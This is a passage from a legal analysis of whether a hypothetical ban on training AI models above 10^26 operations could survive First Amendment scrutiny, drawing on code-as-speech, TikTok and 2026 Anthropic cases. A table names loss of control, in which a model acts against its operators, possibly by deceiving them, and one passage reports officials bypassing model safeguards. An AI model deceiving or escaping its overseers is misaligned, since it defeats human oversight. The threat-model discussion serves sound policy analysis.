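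Martin called for intermediate scrutiny, quoting *O'Brien*, and said the government must also show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would relieve them. National security could outweigh Junger's interest, but the record did not show whether it did. The government had just amended its rules, so the appeals court told the trial judge to review the new version and to decide first whether Junger could challenge it as a whole or only as it applied to him.

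A developer would like a court to treat training as Martin treated source code, because the government would then have to produce evidence. But Junger wanted other people to read his code, and the sample ban would not prevent that.

### Unlocking a DVD

Film studios encrypt DVDs to prevent copying. In 1999 programmers released a tool that undid the encryption, and Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, posted it on the magazine's website. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids trafficking in tools for bypassing such protections. The Second Circuit ruled for the studios in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

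Judge Krause (2026) reviews these cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* and explains that the Second Circuit considered who receives a program's message. The First Amendment does not cover code that a programmer uses to instruct a computer. Code that communicates with the program's user may be speech if it engages the user's mind, but a mere click to start the program is not enough. The First Amendment does cover code, even object code, that one programmer uses to convey information to another.

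Corley had posted the tool where other programmers could study it, so the First Amendment applied. The court then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. It reasoned that the law applied to the tool because it could make a computer unlock a DVD, and that this ability is not speech, even though the code also conveyed information.

The government could use much of this reasoning to defend the sample ban, because programmers in a training run are instructing computers, not each other. The developer's best argument would be that the eventual users read a chatbot's answers and think about them, which engages the mind far more than a click does. Salib would object that the developer is not the one communicating.

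The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a similar approach to the same copyright statute in *Green v. Department of Justice*. Matthew Green, a computer scientist, wanted to publish a book about security research. Andrew Huang, an engineer, wanted to sell a device for recording and editing protected video and to publish its code. In 2022 the court upheld a trial judge's refusal to block the law while the case continued. It reasoned that the law was content-neutral, and therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny, because it regulates code for what it unlocks, regardless of any message the code carries. In 2024 the court rejected broader challenges to the statute, including a claim that its system of periodic exemptions amounted to a licensing scheme for speech.

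Officials enforcing the copyright statute have to examine a program to see whether it unlocks anything. Officials enforcing the sample ban would only have to count operations, so the ban's wording is even further removed from content. But the number of operations is a much rougher guide to danger than a tool's ability to unlock a DVD.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including files for a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, or to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions for programming a printer to make one. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, argued that all computer code is protected speech.

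The lawsuit moved between courts for years (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026). In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled unanimously for the state. Judge Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but would not presume that it does. Anyone claiming protection must show that the law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. She wrote that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment, and compared building it to building a car engine.

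Krause rejected *Junger*'s analogy between source code and a musical score because nobody uses a score for a purely mechanical purpose. She also denied that an act becomes speech just because someone could learn from it. Robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to rob one, but the First Amendment does not protect robbery.

Under her approach, a judge looks at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but did not explain what many of the files contained or which ones the law covered. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add these details. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether files for printing guns are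 speech or what level of scrutiny would apply.

Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents the decision as confirmation that states may restrict these files. Everytown had supported New Jersey in the case. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find the code expressive enough. Everytown's reading goes too far. The company lost because its complaint was vague, and a better one might have survived.

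The Third Circuit declined in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review it. They argue that the appeals courts now disagree about whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when it shows further signs of expressiveness.

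An AI developer could easily avoid Defense Distributed's mistake, as xAI's detailed complaint against Colorado shows. But under Krause's test, the developer would have to show that the specific activity the law restricts is expressive. The sample ban restricts running code on chips, which looks a lot like building an engine. The developer would have to persuade a judge that building an engine is expressive when the engine produces language.

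### The law about TikTok

The TikTok case is the only one of these disputes that the Supreme Court has decided. The video app had more than 170 million users in the United States. Its parent company, ByteDance, had operations in China, where the law required it to assist the government's intelligence work.

President Trump tried to prohibit dealings with ByteDance in 2020, but judges blocked the measures for exceeding his powers under the statute he had used. ByteDance then negotiated a security agreement with the Biden administration, offering to let Oracle, an American company, inspect its source code and to let officials shut down TikTok in certain circumstances. The administration rejected the final proposal, partly because it did not trust ByteDance to comply and could not monitor whether it did.

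In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States starting January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. The sale had to end Chinese control and rule out any cooperation over data sharing or the algorithm that recommends videos. The government justified the law by saying that China could collect data about Americans through the app and could secretly manipulate what they watched.

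TikTok and some of its users challenged the law in the D.C. Circuit (2024). The government asked for rational basis review under *Arcara*, the adult bookshop case. The judges called this argument "ambitious" and rejected it because TikTok engages in speech when it selects and arranges videos, and the law singled TikTok out.

The court found it harder to choose between intermediate and strict scrutiny. The law did not mention content, and the concern about data was unrelated to content. But the concern about manipulation was partly about what Americans would see, and government lawyers had named Taiwan as a likely topic. Nobody had identified a part of the law that rested on the data concern alone, so the majority assumed that strict scrutiny applied to the whole law and upheld it under that standard.

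Few laws survive strict scrutiny, and the majority called its decision to uphold this one "fact-bound". It gave great weight to the years that Congress and two presidents had spent studying the problem. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. But the judges accepted the government's prediction that TikTok would try to comply if China asked, partly because ByteDance had already censored content abroad at China's request. They also noted that a new owner could show users the same videos.

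Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed with the outcome but would have applied intermediate scrutiny. He pointed out that Congress had restricted foreign control of American radio since 1912. He thought Congress was worried about who might secretly control the app, not which opinions they might promote. He suggested that China might even want to promote anti-Chinese videos to create the impression of American hostility and justify something it planned to do.

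Srinivasan also doubted that the data concern alone would require even intermediate scrutiny, because any business that collects a lot of data could pose the same risk. A government defending the sample ban could make a similar point about developers of weather models. It would have more trouble relying on his historical argument, since Congress has no comparable tradition of limiting how much anyone may compute.

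### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court heard *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 10, 2025 and ruled a week later, two days before the ban was due to begin. All nine justices voted to uphold the law. The Court stressed that its unsigned opinion was narrow and written in a hurry.

The Supreme Court was less certain than the judges below that the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law. The law regulated ownership of a company, and TikTok could not name a case in which the Court had treated such a rule as a direct regulation of expression. TikTok's claim seemed closer to the kind covered by the exception in *Arcara*, for laws that regulate something else but disproportionately burden people engaged in expression. The justices admitted that the Court "has not articulated a clear framework" for when such a burden triggers heightened review. They did not provide one and assumed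 for the sake of argument that the exception applied.

A developer challenging the sample ban would face the same open question of whether First Amendment review applies. The justices listed three features of the TikTok law that might weigh against such review: its focus on a foreign government, that government's status as an adversary, and the causal steps between the law and the burden on speech. An American developer could argue that the first two don't apply to it. But at least as many causal steps separate the ban from a burden on speech. The developer would have to complete the training run, refine the model and release it, and someone would have to ask the model a question, before the ban could be said to have prevented any speech.

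The Court then found the law content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. The law restricted TikTok because of foreign control, and TikTok could not avoid it by changing what it showed. (A developer likewise could not avoid the sample ban by training on different texts.) The law's aim of protecting data was unrelated to any message. Laws that name a particular speaker can be a disguised attack on its views, but the Court found that Congress had treated TikTok differently because of its size, the data it collected and its exposure to a foreign adversary. The Court warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

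TikTok disputed the danger, arguing that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The justices deferred to Congress, following the Court's *Turner* decisions about cable television. They asked only whether lawmakers had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and accepted that China might use the data even if it had not done so yet. They deferred more because the case involved national security and foreign policy, and it is unclear how much of that added deference would apply to a limit on American companies.

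The challengers also proposed milder measures, including disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and the security agreement that officials had rejected. As in *Ward*, the existence of alternatives did not make the law invalid. The justices concluded that the government had not ignored milder methods that had already worked elsewhere, and that the law was not substantially broader than necessary. Unlike the sample ban, the TikTok law was conditional, because ByteDance could end the ban by selling the app. In reaching their conclusion, the justices observed that Congress had chosen this "conditional ban" instead of banning TikTok outright.

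Justice Sotomayor joined most of the opinion, but thought earlier cases left no doubt that the First Amendment applied. Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He had "serious reservations" about whether the law was content-neutral, but thought preventing a foreign adversary from harvesting Americans' data was a compelling interest. He also found the law appropriately tailored, since officials had spent years exploring alternatives.

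In the TikTok case, the Court relied on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch was pleased that it had ignored the classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers had not been allowed to see. If the government's best evidence about dangerous AI models were secret, the government might have to defend a training ban without that evidence.

### When one of the reasons concerns content

TikTok argued that the government's fear of manipulated videos required strict scrutiny of the whole law, even if the concern about data was content-neutral. The justices knew of no case in which the Court had settled the level of review for an Act of Congress with both content-based and content-neutral justifications. They did not settle that question or decide whether the fear of manipulation was about content.

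Instead they asked, as the challengers had proposed, whether Congress would have passed the law for the neutral reason alone, and they concluded that it would have. The House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data, and no legislator appeared to have disputed the data risk. The bill had also passed with large bipartisan majorities, 352–65 in the House and 79–18 in the Senate.

The challengers' best evidence that the law targeted content was the clause barring cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, which looks like a rule about what people watch. The government explained that ByteDance trained the algorithm on Americans' data and would not agree to stop. The justices accepted that the clause therefore also protected data.

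The other justification troubled Gorsuch. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote, adding that journalists make such decisions all the time without announcing them.

Suppose Congress banned large training runs partly because the models might help terrorists make weapons and partly because they might spread political falsehoods. The government could try to keep intermediate scrutiny by showing that Congress would have passed the bill because of the weapons danger alone. It would struggle if the committee reports and speeches were mostly about falsehoods. Even with a good legislative record, it could not be sure that intermediate scrutiny would apply, because the justices used the test the challengers proposed without adopting it as a general rule.

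### Banning the making of something

The laws applied to Karn's diskette, Corley's tool and ByteDance's app restricted who could distribute, receive or own something that already existed, whereas the sample ban would stop a model from being made.

This difference helps the government when a judge asks whether the First Amendment applies at all. Giving code to other people resembles publishing, and Bernstein and Junger did well partly because they wanted others to read their code. New Jersey's gun law closely parallels both situations, with one rule restricting files for printing guns and another against printing them. The sample ban is more like the rule against printing. Defense Distributed argued that the file restriction violated the freedom of speech, but that the printing rule violated the right to bear arms. The Third Circuit dismissed the second claim because nobody had alleged being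 prevented from printing a gun.

If the judge also asks whether the ban is too broad, its difference from the earlier restrictions hurts the government. Readers abroad could still buy Schneier's book, Junger could still export his printed chapter, and TikTok's users could have watched the same videos under a new owner. The sample ban would leave no copy of the forbidden model in any format. Selling the company or moving the work to a more trustworthy developer would not lift the ban, because nobody could lawfully do the training. The judges in *Alvarez*, the case about recording the police, objected to a law that stopped speech at the beginning of the process.

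The government could reply that a ban on TikTok would have taken a service away from 170 million users, while nobody has yet said or learned anything through an untrained model. Courts may well give more weight to an actual loss than a hypothetical one. But the government's evidence of harm would also be hypothetical. Officials knew what Karn's diskette would do, whereas for an untrained model they would have to rely on a prediction about what systems of that size can do.

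A developer would be less likely than TikTok to get First Amendment review, but if it did, it would have a stronger argument that the ban was too broad. The government would lose its advantage on the first issue if a judge assumed that the First Amendment applied, as Richey and the Supreme Court did. The government would then have to explain why Congress had banned making these models instead of controlling who could use them.

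The government's best explanation for banning training may be that model weights are a computer file, and a stolen or leaked file is very hard to recall. By the time a court ordered Corley to take down the DVD decryption program, hundreds of other websites had copies.

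## Is the purpose of the ban unrelated to suppressing ideas?

Under the third condition in *O'Brien*, the government's interest must be "unrelated to the suppression of free expression". If a judge finds that the interest is related to suppressing expression, *O'Brien* no longer applies and the government has to meet strict scrutiny. The ban could then fail if a milder rule, such as compulsory safety tests, would serve the same interest.

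The government would first point out that the ban's text refers only to a number of operations. An inspector could enforce it from chip logs and electricity bills without reading the training data or asking the model a question. The developer would answer that Congress is afraid of what large models can do, and much of what a language model does is produce language.

### The wording and the reasons behind it

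Clyde Reed was the pastor of a small church in Gilbert, Arizona, that owned no building and held services wherever it could find space. Members put out signs each weekend to tell people where to go. The town's code allowed a sign with an ideological message to cover up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A sign directing people to an event could cover only six square feet and go up no more than 12 hours before the event. The town cited the church for breaking the time limits.

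The majority in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) told judges to read a law's text before considering the government's reasons for it. If the text draws lines by subject or message, strict scrutiny applies, however innocent those reasons are. A neutrally worded law still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or passed it because it disagreed with the message.

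*City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) limited which laws count as content-based at the textual step. Austin allowed digital screens on signs advertising things on the same site, but not on billboards advertising things elsewhere. The appeals court called the rule content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which kind it was. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a rule does not single out a topic merely because an official must read a sign to learn whether its subject is at that location. It sent the case back, noting that an improper purpose could still make a neutral-looking rule content-based.

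The sample ban would pass the textual step under either decision. Three justices dissented in *Austin* because the city's rule depended on what a sign said, but even they would have little objection to a rule that officials can enforce without reading anything. The parties would instead dispute Congress's reasons for enacting the ban.

Using a neutral unit of measurement does not settle that dispute. In 1974 Congress limited independent spending for or against a particular federal candidate to $1,000 a year. Dollars are as neutral a unit as operations, yet in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court refused to apply *O'Brien*, because the limit reduced speech and was partly meant to keep wealthy speakers from having too much influence. A developer would say that limiting computation likewise makes speech less capable. But Congress had limited money spent on one kind of message, whereas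 the sample ban limits computation for every purpose, including many that involve no words.

### When a state calls speech conduct

Calling the ban a regulation of computation will not by itself help the government much after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law forbade counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support and assist with a gender transition. Colorado said it was regulating a treatment. Two lower courts agreed and applied rational basis review.

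In March 2026 the justices reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the state could not turn Chiles's words into conduct by calling them a "therapeutic modality". Colorado's law also covered physical methods such as electric shocks, but the Court considered the law as it applied to Chiles, who only spoke with her clients and had no wish to use those methods. Colorado pointed out that she could still write papers and criticize the law. The majority agreed, but did not think this excused a rule that forbade one viewpoint in conversations with her own clients.

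The majority also restated two situations in which a law about conduct can burden speech without facing strict scrutiny. The speech may be closely tied to a separate crime, as an offer to sell contraband is, or the law may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content. The Court's example of the second was a ban on outdoor fires, which would stop a protester from burning a flag but would also apply to any other fire.

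After *Chiles*, the government could not rely only on the ban's coverage of weather models to answer a chatbot developer's challenge, because the court would ask how the ban affects the chatbot. But the decision helps challengers of the sample ban less than NetChoice suggests when it reads *Chiles* as the end of a "labeling game" in which states rename speech as conduct. The sample ban closely resembles the ban on outdoor fires. A developer would break it by exceeding 10^26 operations, whatever its model later outputs, whereas Chiles could break Colorado's law only by saying particular things.

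### Harms that depend on what someone reads

A developer would do better to ask why Congress is worried about large models. In *O'Brien*, Chief Justice Warren distinguished the draft-card law from cases in which the government regulates conduct "because the communication allegedly integral to the conduct is itself thought to be harmful".

In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of Gregory Lee Johnson, who had burned an American flag in Dallas during the 1984 Republican convention. Texas had convicted him of desecrating a venerated object. The state said it wanted to keep the peace and to preserve the flag as a symbol of national unity, but nobody had disturbed the peace. Five of the nine justices held that the concern about symbolism arose only because Johnson's act sent a message, since someone who respectfully burns a worn-out flag does the symbol no harm.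 Because the state's purpose was therefore related to suppressing expression, *O'Brien* did not apply, and Texas lost under a stricter standard.

The Court described the line between neutral and non-neutral purposes in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about buffer zones around Massachusetts abortion clinics. Keeping the entrances clear was a neutral reason to restrict people on the sidewalk, but sparing patients from upsetting words would not have been, because that harm comes from the effect of speech on its audience.

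The dangers that people usually attribute to very capable AI models fall on both sides of this line.

| Danger | How the harm happens | Whose mind it passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyberattack | A model breaks into computers and runs commands on them | Nobody's |
| Loss of control | A model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it | Nobody's, unless it deceives them |
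| Runaway AI research | Models build stronger models faster than people can check them | Nobody's |
| Weapons instructions | Someone reads an answer and follows it | The weapon maker's |
| Fraud | Someone believes a false message and sends money | The victim's |
| Political persuasion | Voters read arguments or falsehoods and change their views | The voters' |

Cyberattacks and loss of control are the government's safest reasons for the ban. When a model breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital's computers execute its commands without anyone having to be persuaded, even though a developer could call those commands language. In the DVD case, the court similarly allowed Congress to restrict a program because of what it could make a machine do. Some accounts of loss of control involve a model deceiving its supervisors, so their beliefs would matter. Even then, the government's concern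 would be that the system had escaped supervision, regardless of what the supervisors believed.

Preventing political persuasion, by contrast, is clearly related to suppressing ideas. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law partly because the state had burdened speech that it found "too persuasive". If Congress banned large models because they might be too persuasive about politics, the ban would fail O'Brien's third condition, even if its text mentioned only the number of training operations.

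Fraud also works by changing what someone believes, but, like defamation, it is one of a few historic categories of speech that governments may restrict without automatically facing strict scrutiny. A concern about fraud would therefore hurt the government's case less than a concern about persuasion. But it would be a weak reason for a total ban, because generating a convincing fake email takes little computation.

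Weapons instructions are hard to classify, and they matter because legislators often mention them. The eventual harm is physical, but it happens only if a person reads an answer and acts on it. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which concerned advice to terrorist groups, is a problem for the government. The statute allowed the plaintiffs to share general knowledge but not a "specific skill" or "specialized knowledge", so whether they committed a crime depended on what they said. Directions for growing a pathogen are surely specialized knowledge too. *Chiles* describes the review in *Holder* as strict scrutiny.

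The government could reply that no one can violate the sample ban by speaking, unlike the terrorism statute. That is a good answer about the ban's wording, but challengers could still attack Congress's reasons for it. On that question, some precedent is more favorable to the government. The lawyer Michel Paradis notes in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that appeals courts have applied the O'Brien test to the spread of instructions for tax evasion, making illegal drugs and contract killing.

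Justice Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles*, joined by Justice Sotomayor, may also help. She wrote that the case would have been harder if Colorado's law had been content-based but viewpoint-neutral. She added that the Court has often been less strict about content-based laws when there was no real concern that officials were censoring ideas they disliked. A recipe for nerve gas doesn't take a side in any debate. But only two justices signed that opinion, and the majority's general rule is that strict scrutiny applies to all content-based laws.

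If Congress passed the ban because it feared cyberattacks and loss of control, a court would probably find its purpose content-neutral. If Congress was also worried about weapons, the government would still have the stronger argument, though less clearly. It could argue that Congress would have passed the ban for the neutral reasons alone, as the Supreme Court concluded about the TikTok law.

### Are large language models speech in themselves?

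Paradis would not reach the government's reasons for the ban, because he thinks a law about the size of language models is a law about speech. His examples include a 2023 presidential order and a California bill that both used computation to decide which models to regulate.

Paradis's argument depends on separating an AI system's algorithms from its weights. He accepts that courts can usually judge restrictions on algorithms, which are instructions, under *O'Brien*. Weights are data, and in a language model they encode a representation of an enormous body of writing that people selected and arranged so that the model would represent the world in a certain way. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, that people who compile the speech of others are protected. Paradis reasons that if the writing is speech and choosing it is expressive, the resulting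 model should be no less protected than its parts. He leaves aside models trained on things like protein folding or the game of Go.

Critics object that nobody can read a model's weights. Paradis replies that nobody can read the marks on a CD either, and that a machine has to decode nearly all electronic speech. He also thinks a model can have a point of view, since one trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer quite differently from one trained on MSNBC's. These are good replies, but unlike a CD player, which plays back what someone recorded, a language model writes sentences that nobody put in its weights.

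The argument goes wrong at the last step, where Paradis concludes that a law limiting the size of these models must face strict scrutiny. Even if weights are pure speech, the level of scrutiny depends on whether the law is based on content. Paradis compares limits on model size to laws about image resolution or musical tone. But music is fully protected, and in *Ward* the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a city's control of how loudly musicians played. A limit on computation is closer to a limit on volume than to a rule about which songs a band may play. The Fox News example also suggests that the sample ban is not based on content, because a developer could train both models under it as long as each run stayed below 10^26 operations.

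*Sorrell* would give Paradis more support. Vermont pharmacies kept records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data companies bought the records and supplied them to drug manufacturers, whose sales staff used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The state argued that it was regulating a commodity. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the state and compared the law to one that stopped trade magazines from buying or using ink.

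A developer would compare the computation used to train a language model to a printer's ink. The comparison is fair, but *Sorrell* was decided on the ground that Vermont had taken a side in an argument about expensive drugs. Researchers could use the same records that salespeople could not, and the legislature had complained in its findings that the salespeople's messages conflicted with the state's goals. The sample ban has no list of approved and disapproved uses. It would resemble Vermont's law much more closely if Congress let universities exceed the threshold for research but did not let companies exceed it for commercial chatbots.

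Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues for protecting model output as speech without relying on any theory about weights. He is responding partly to a Florida judge who declined in 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's words as speech. Like xAI, Barthold relies on readers' right to receive information and on developers' editorial choices. He rejects the claim that a chatbot is a defective product. Books are products too, he writes, and he suggests that product liability is for physical defects such as an exploding binding, not for a book's words.

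Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to show that governments cannot get around readers' rights by regulating suppliers. Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for stocking an obscene book, even if they did not know what was in it. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because cautious booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. A developer could argue that a ban on training also restricts readers by restricting their supplier.

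But the Los Angeles rule gave booksellers a reason to avoid risky subjects. The sample ban doesn't give developers such a reason, because changing the subject matter of the training data would not make a run legal. Barthold himself accepts that a state can regulate an AI company's cybersecurity or energy use, as long as it does not regulate the model's output. A limit on computation is more like a limit on electricity than any of the rules he attacks, most of which concern chatbots that give professional advice or act as friends to children.

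### A rule that only a few companies can break

A developer could also use *Minneapolis Star & Tribune v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) to get past *Arcara*. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on paper and ink without finding that anyone had meant to punish a newspaper. Only 11 publishers owed the tax in 1974, and they produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation papers. The company that sued, which published the two big Minneapolis dailies, paid about two-thirds of the revenue.

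The Court objected that Minnesota had created a special tax for the press when it could have taxed businesses in general. It reasoned that a legislature must answer to everyone affected by a general tax, but can threaten a few publishers with little political risk. The Court also thought the exemption made the tax look more like a penalty on the largest papers than a favour to the rest.

A developer could make both complaints about the sample ban. Most companies will never come near the threshold, so they have no reason to oppose it. The ban does not name the few companies that will, but Minnesota's tax did not name the Star and Tribune either.

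The government would answer with *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), in which cable companies challenged a law that made them carry local television stations. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny. It said that a law does not trigger strict scrutiny merely because it covers one medium and not others. Congress may treat a medium differently because of some special characteristic, and each cable operator controlled nearly all the television that came into a subscriber's home.

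Congress would justify the sample ban by saying that the danger grows with the scale of training. If so, a law against the danger will fall on the few companies that train at that scale. Minnesota could not have made this argument, because it wanted revenue, and a dollar from a large newspaper is worth the same to a treasury as a dollar from any other business. The ban would also cover more companies over time, because chips keep getting cheaper and faster, which will let more developers reach a fixed threshold.

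This answer depends on the link between computation and danger. If a developer could show that many models just below the threshold are as dangerous as those above it, the threshold would start to resemble Minnesota's exemption, which spared small papers for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the tax. A judge would probably treat that evidence as a problem of fit, not as proof that Congress wanted to silence anyone, and would still apply intermediate scrutiny. The government could lose under that test.

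### Suspicions about motive

Finally, the developer might argue that the safety rationale is a pretext for suppressing ideas. For example, members of Congress might have complained for months about a popular chatbot's politics, then voted for a law that stopped its maker from building the next version.

O'Brien argued that Congress had passed the draft-card amendment to suppress speech. Only three members had said anything of substance about it during the floor debates, and they had talked about protesters. The House passed it 393–1. Warren replied that the Court would not strike down an otherwise constitutional law because of an "alleged illicit legislative motive". He reasoned that hundreds of members may vote for a bill for different reasons than the one who gives a speech about it. Striking the law down would also be futile, because Congress could pass the same text again after somebody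 gave a wiser speech. The committee reports mentioned defiant protesters, but also the fear that destroying cards would disrupt the draft.

Lower courts have followed *O'Brien* on legislative motive. In 2015 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, considered an Alabama law that limited payroll deductions for groups involved in politics. A teachers' association claimed that legislators had passed the law in retaliation for the association's political activity, and it demanded their files. The court quashed the demands, holding that *O'Brien* rules out a claim that an otherwise valid statute is unconstitutional because legislators passed it to retaliate.

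This is in tension with *Reed* and *Austin*, which tell judges to consider a law's purpose. In practice, the Court seems to distinguish between the justification for a law and the private feelings of the legislators who voted for it. It looks for the justification in the law's text, the official findings and what the law does. It also read the committee reports in both *O'Brien* and the TikTok case. The Court gives much less weight to angry speeches and social media posts.

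They matter much more when the president or an agency acts against a particular company, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had let the military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On February 26 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

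In a retaliation case, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) points out that refusing a contract term isn't necessarily speech, but it treats officials' words, such as Trump's "WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth's "corporate virtue-signaling", as close to an admission that they were punishing Anthropic for what it expressed.

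In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on this claim. It noted that the company's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. An official memorandum said the risk had increased because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Three days before the measures, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply the model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that the company might sabotage the armed forces.

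The ruling protects what Anthropic said in public and to officials. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined, had argued more broadly that the company's design choices, including Claude's safeguards, are protected expression. A ruling that accepted this argument would have been far more useful to someone challenging a limit on training, but the court did not need to go that far because Anthropic had stated its views in words.

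A second court has ruled against Anthropic. The Pentagon had also designated the company under another statute, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. MeriTalk reported that in April the court refused to suspend this designation because Anthropic had not shown that its speech "has been chilled" during the litigation. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, finding that Hegseth had acted within the statute and the Constitution. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

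Between these rulings, the government restricted Anthropic's models directly. On June 12 it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disputed the rationale but took both models offline (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

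The June order would be harder to attack as retaliation than the February measures. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official criticized the company for "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities. That is mainly a complaint about how Anthropic handled a security problem. Anthropic could cite the hostility in February as evidence of the motive for the June order, but it would need to connect the two, and the order has a plausible technical reason of its own.

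The February case would not apply easily to the sample ban either. Trump and Hegseth had singled out one company by name and stated their reasons in the measures themselves. The California court contrasted this with a 2026 Ninth Circuit case about a presidential order affecting federal employees' unions. In that case, the hostile remarks appeared in a sheet of talking points that accompanied the order, and the appeals court concluded that the president would have issued the order anyway. Those remarks were not enough to defeat an order by one person, so a few hostile speeches would hardly defeat a statute that hundreds of legislators had voted for.

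A developer would have a better chance if the suspicious evidence were in the law itself. For example, the administration's favourite AI company might have just finished a run of 3 × 10^26 operations when the administration's loudest critic was about to start one of 4 × 10^26. If Congress then set the limit at 3.5 × 10^26 without a technical explanation, the developer could make its case without relying on anyone's speeches. Warren left room for this argument in *O'Brien*, where he explained an earlier decision against a Louisiana newspaper tax by the tax's inevitable effect. The tax had applied only to papers with a circulation above 20,000, nearly all of which opposed Senator Huey Long.

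## Is preventing AI catastrophe a substantial interest, and how much proof is needed?

Even with a neutral purpose, the sample ban would survive *O'Brien* only if Congress has the power to pass it and it furthers an important or substantial interest. Congress very probably has that power. Preventing a catastrophe is plainly an important interest, but courts also ask whether the danger is real and whether the law would reduce it. The evidence on both questions is mixed.

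### Congress's power over large training runs

Congress can regulate economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce, even if each instance of it looks local. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Californians to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use, because home growers as a group could affect the national market. A training run of 10^26 operations uses so many chips that a developer would have trouble calling it local, even if the developer never sold access to the model.

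The developer's best precedent would be *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on having a gun near a school, partly because gun possession was not an economic activity and the statute did not require a link to interstate commerce. The sample ban doesn't mention interstate commerce either, but large-scale training is obviously economic, and Congress could add a clause requiring that the chips have crossed state lines. A state would not need a specific power, because states have general authority to protect public safety. A developer might still argue that federal law overrides the state's ban or that the ban interferes too much with trade between states.

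### What the government has to prove

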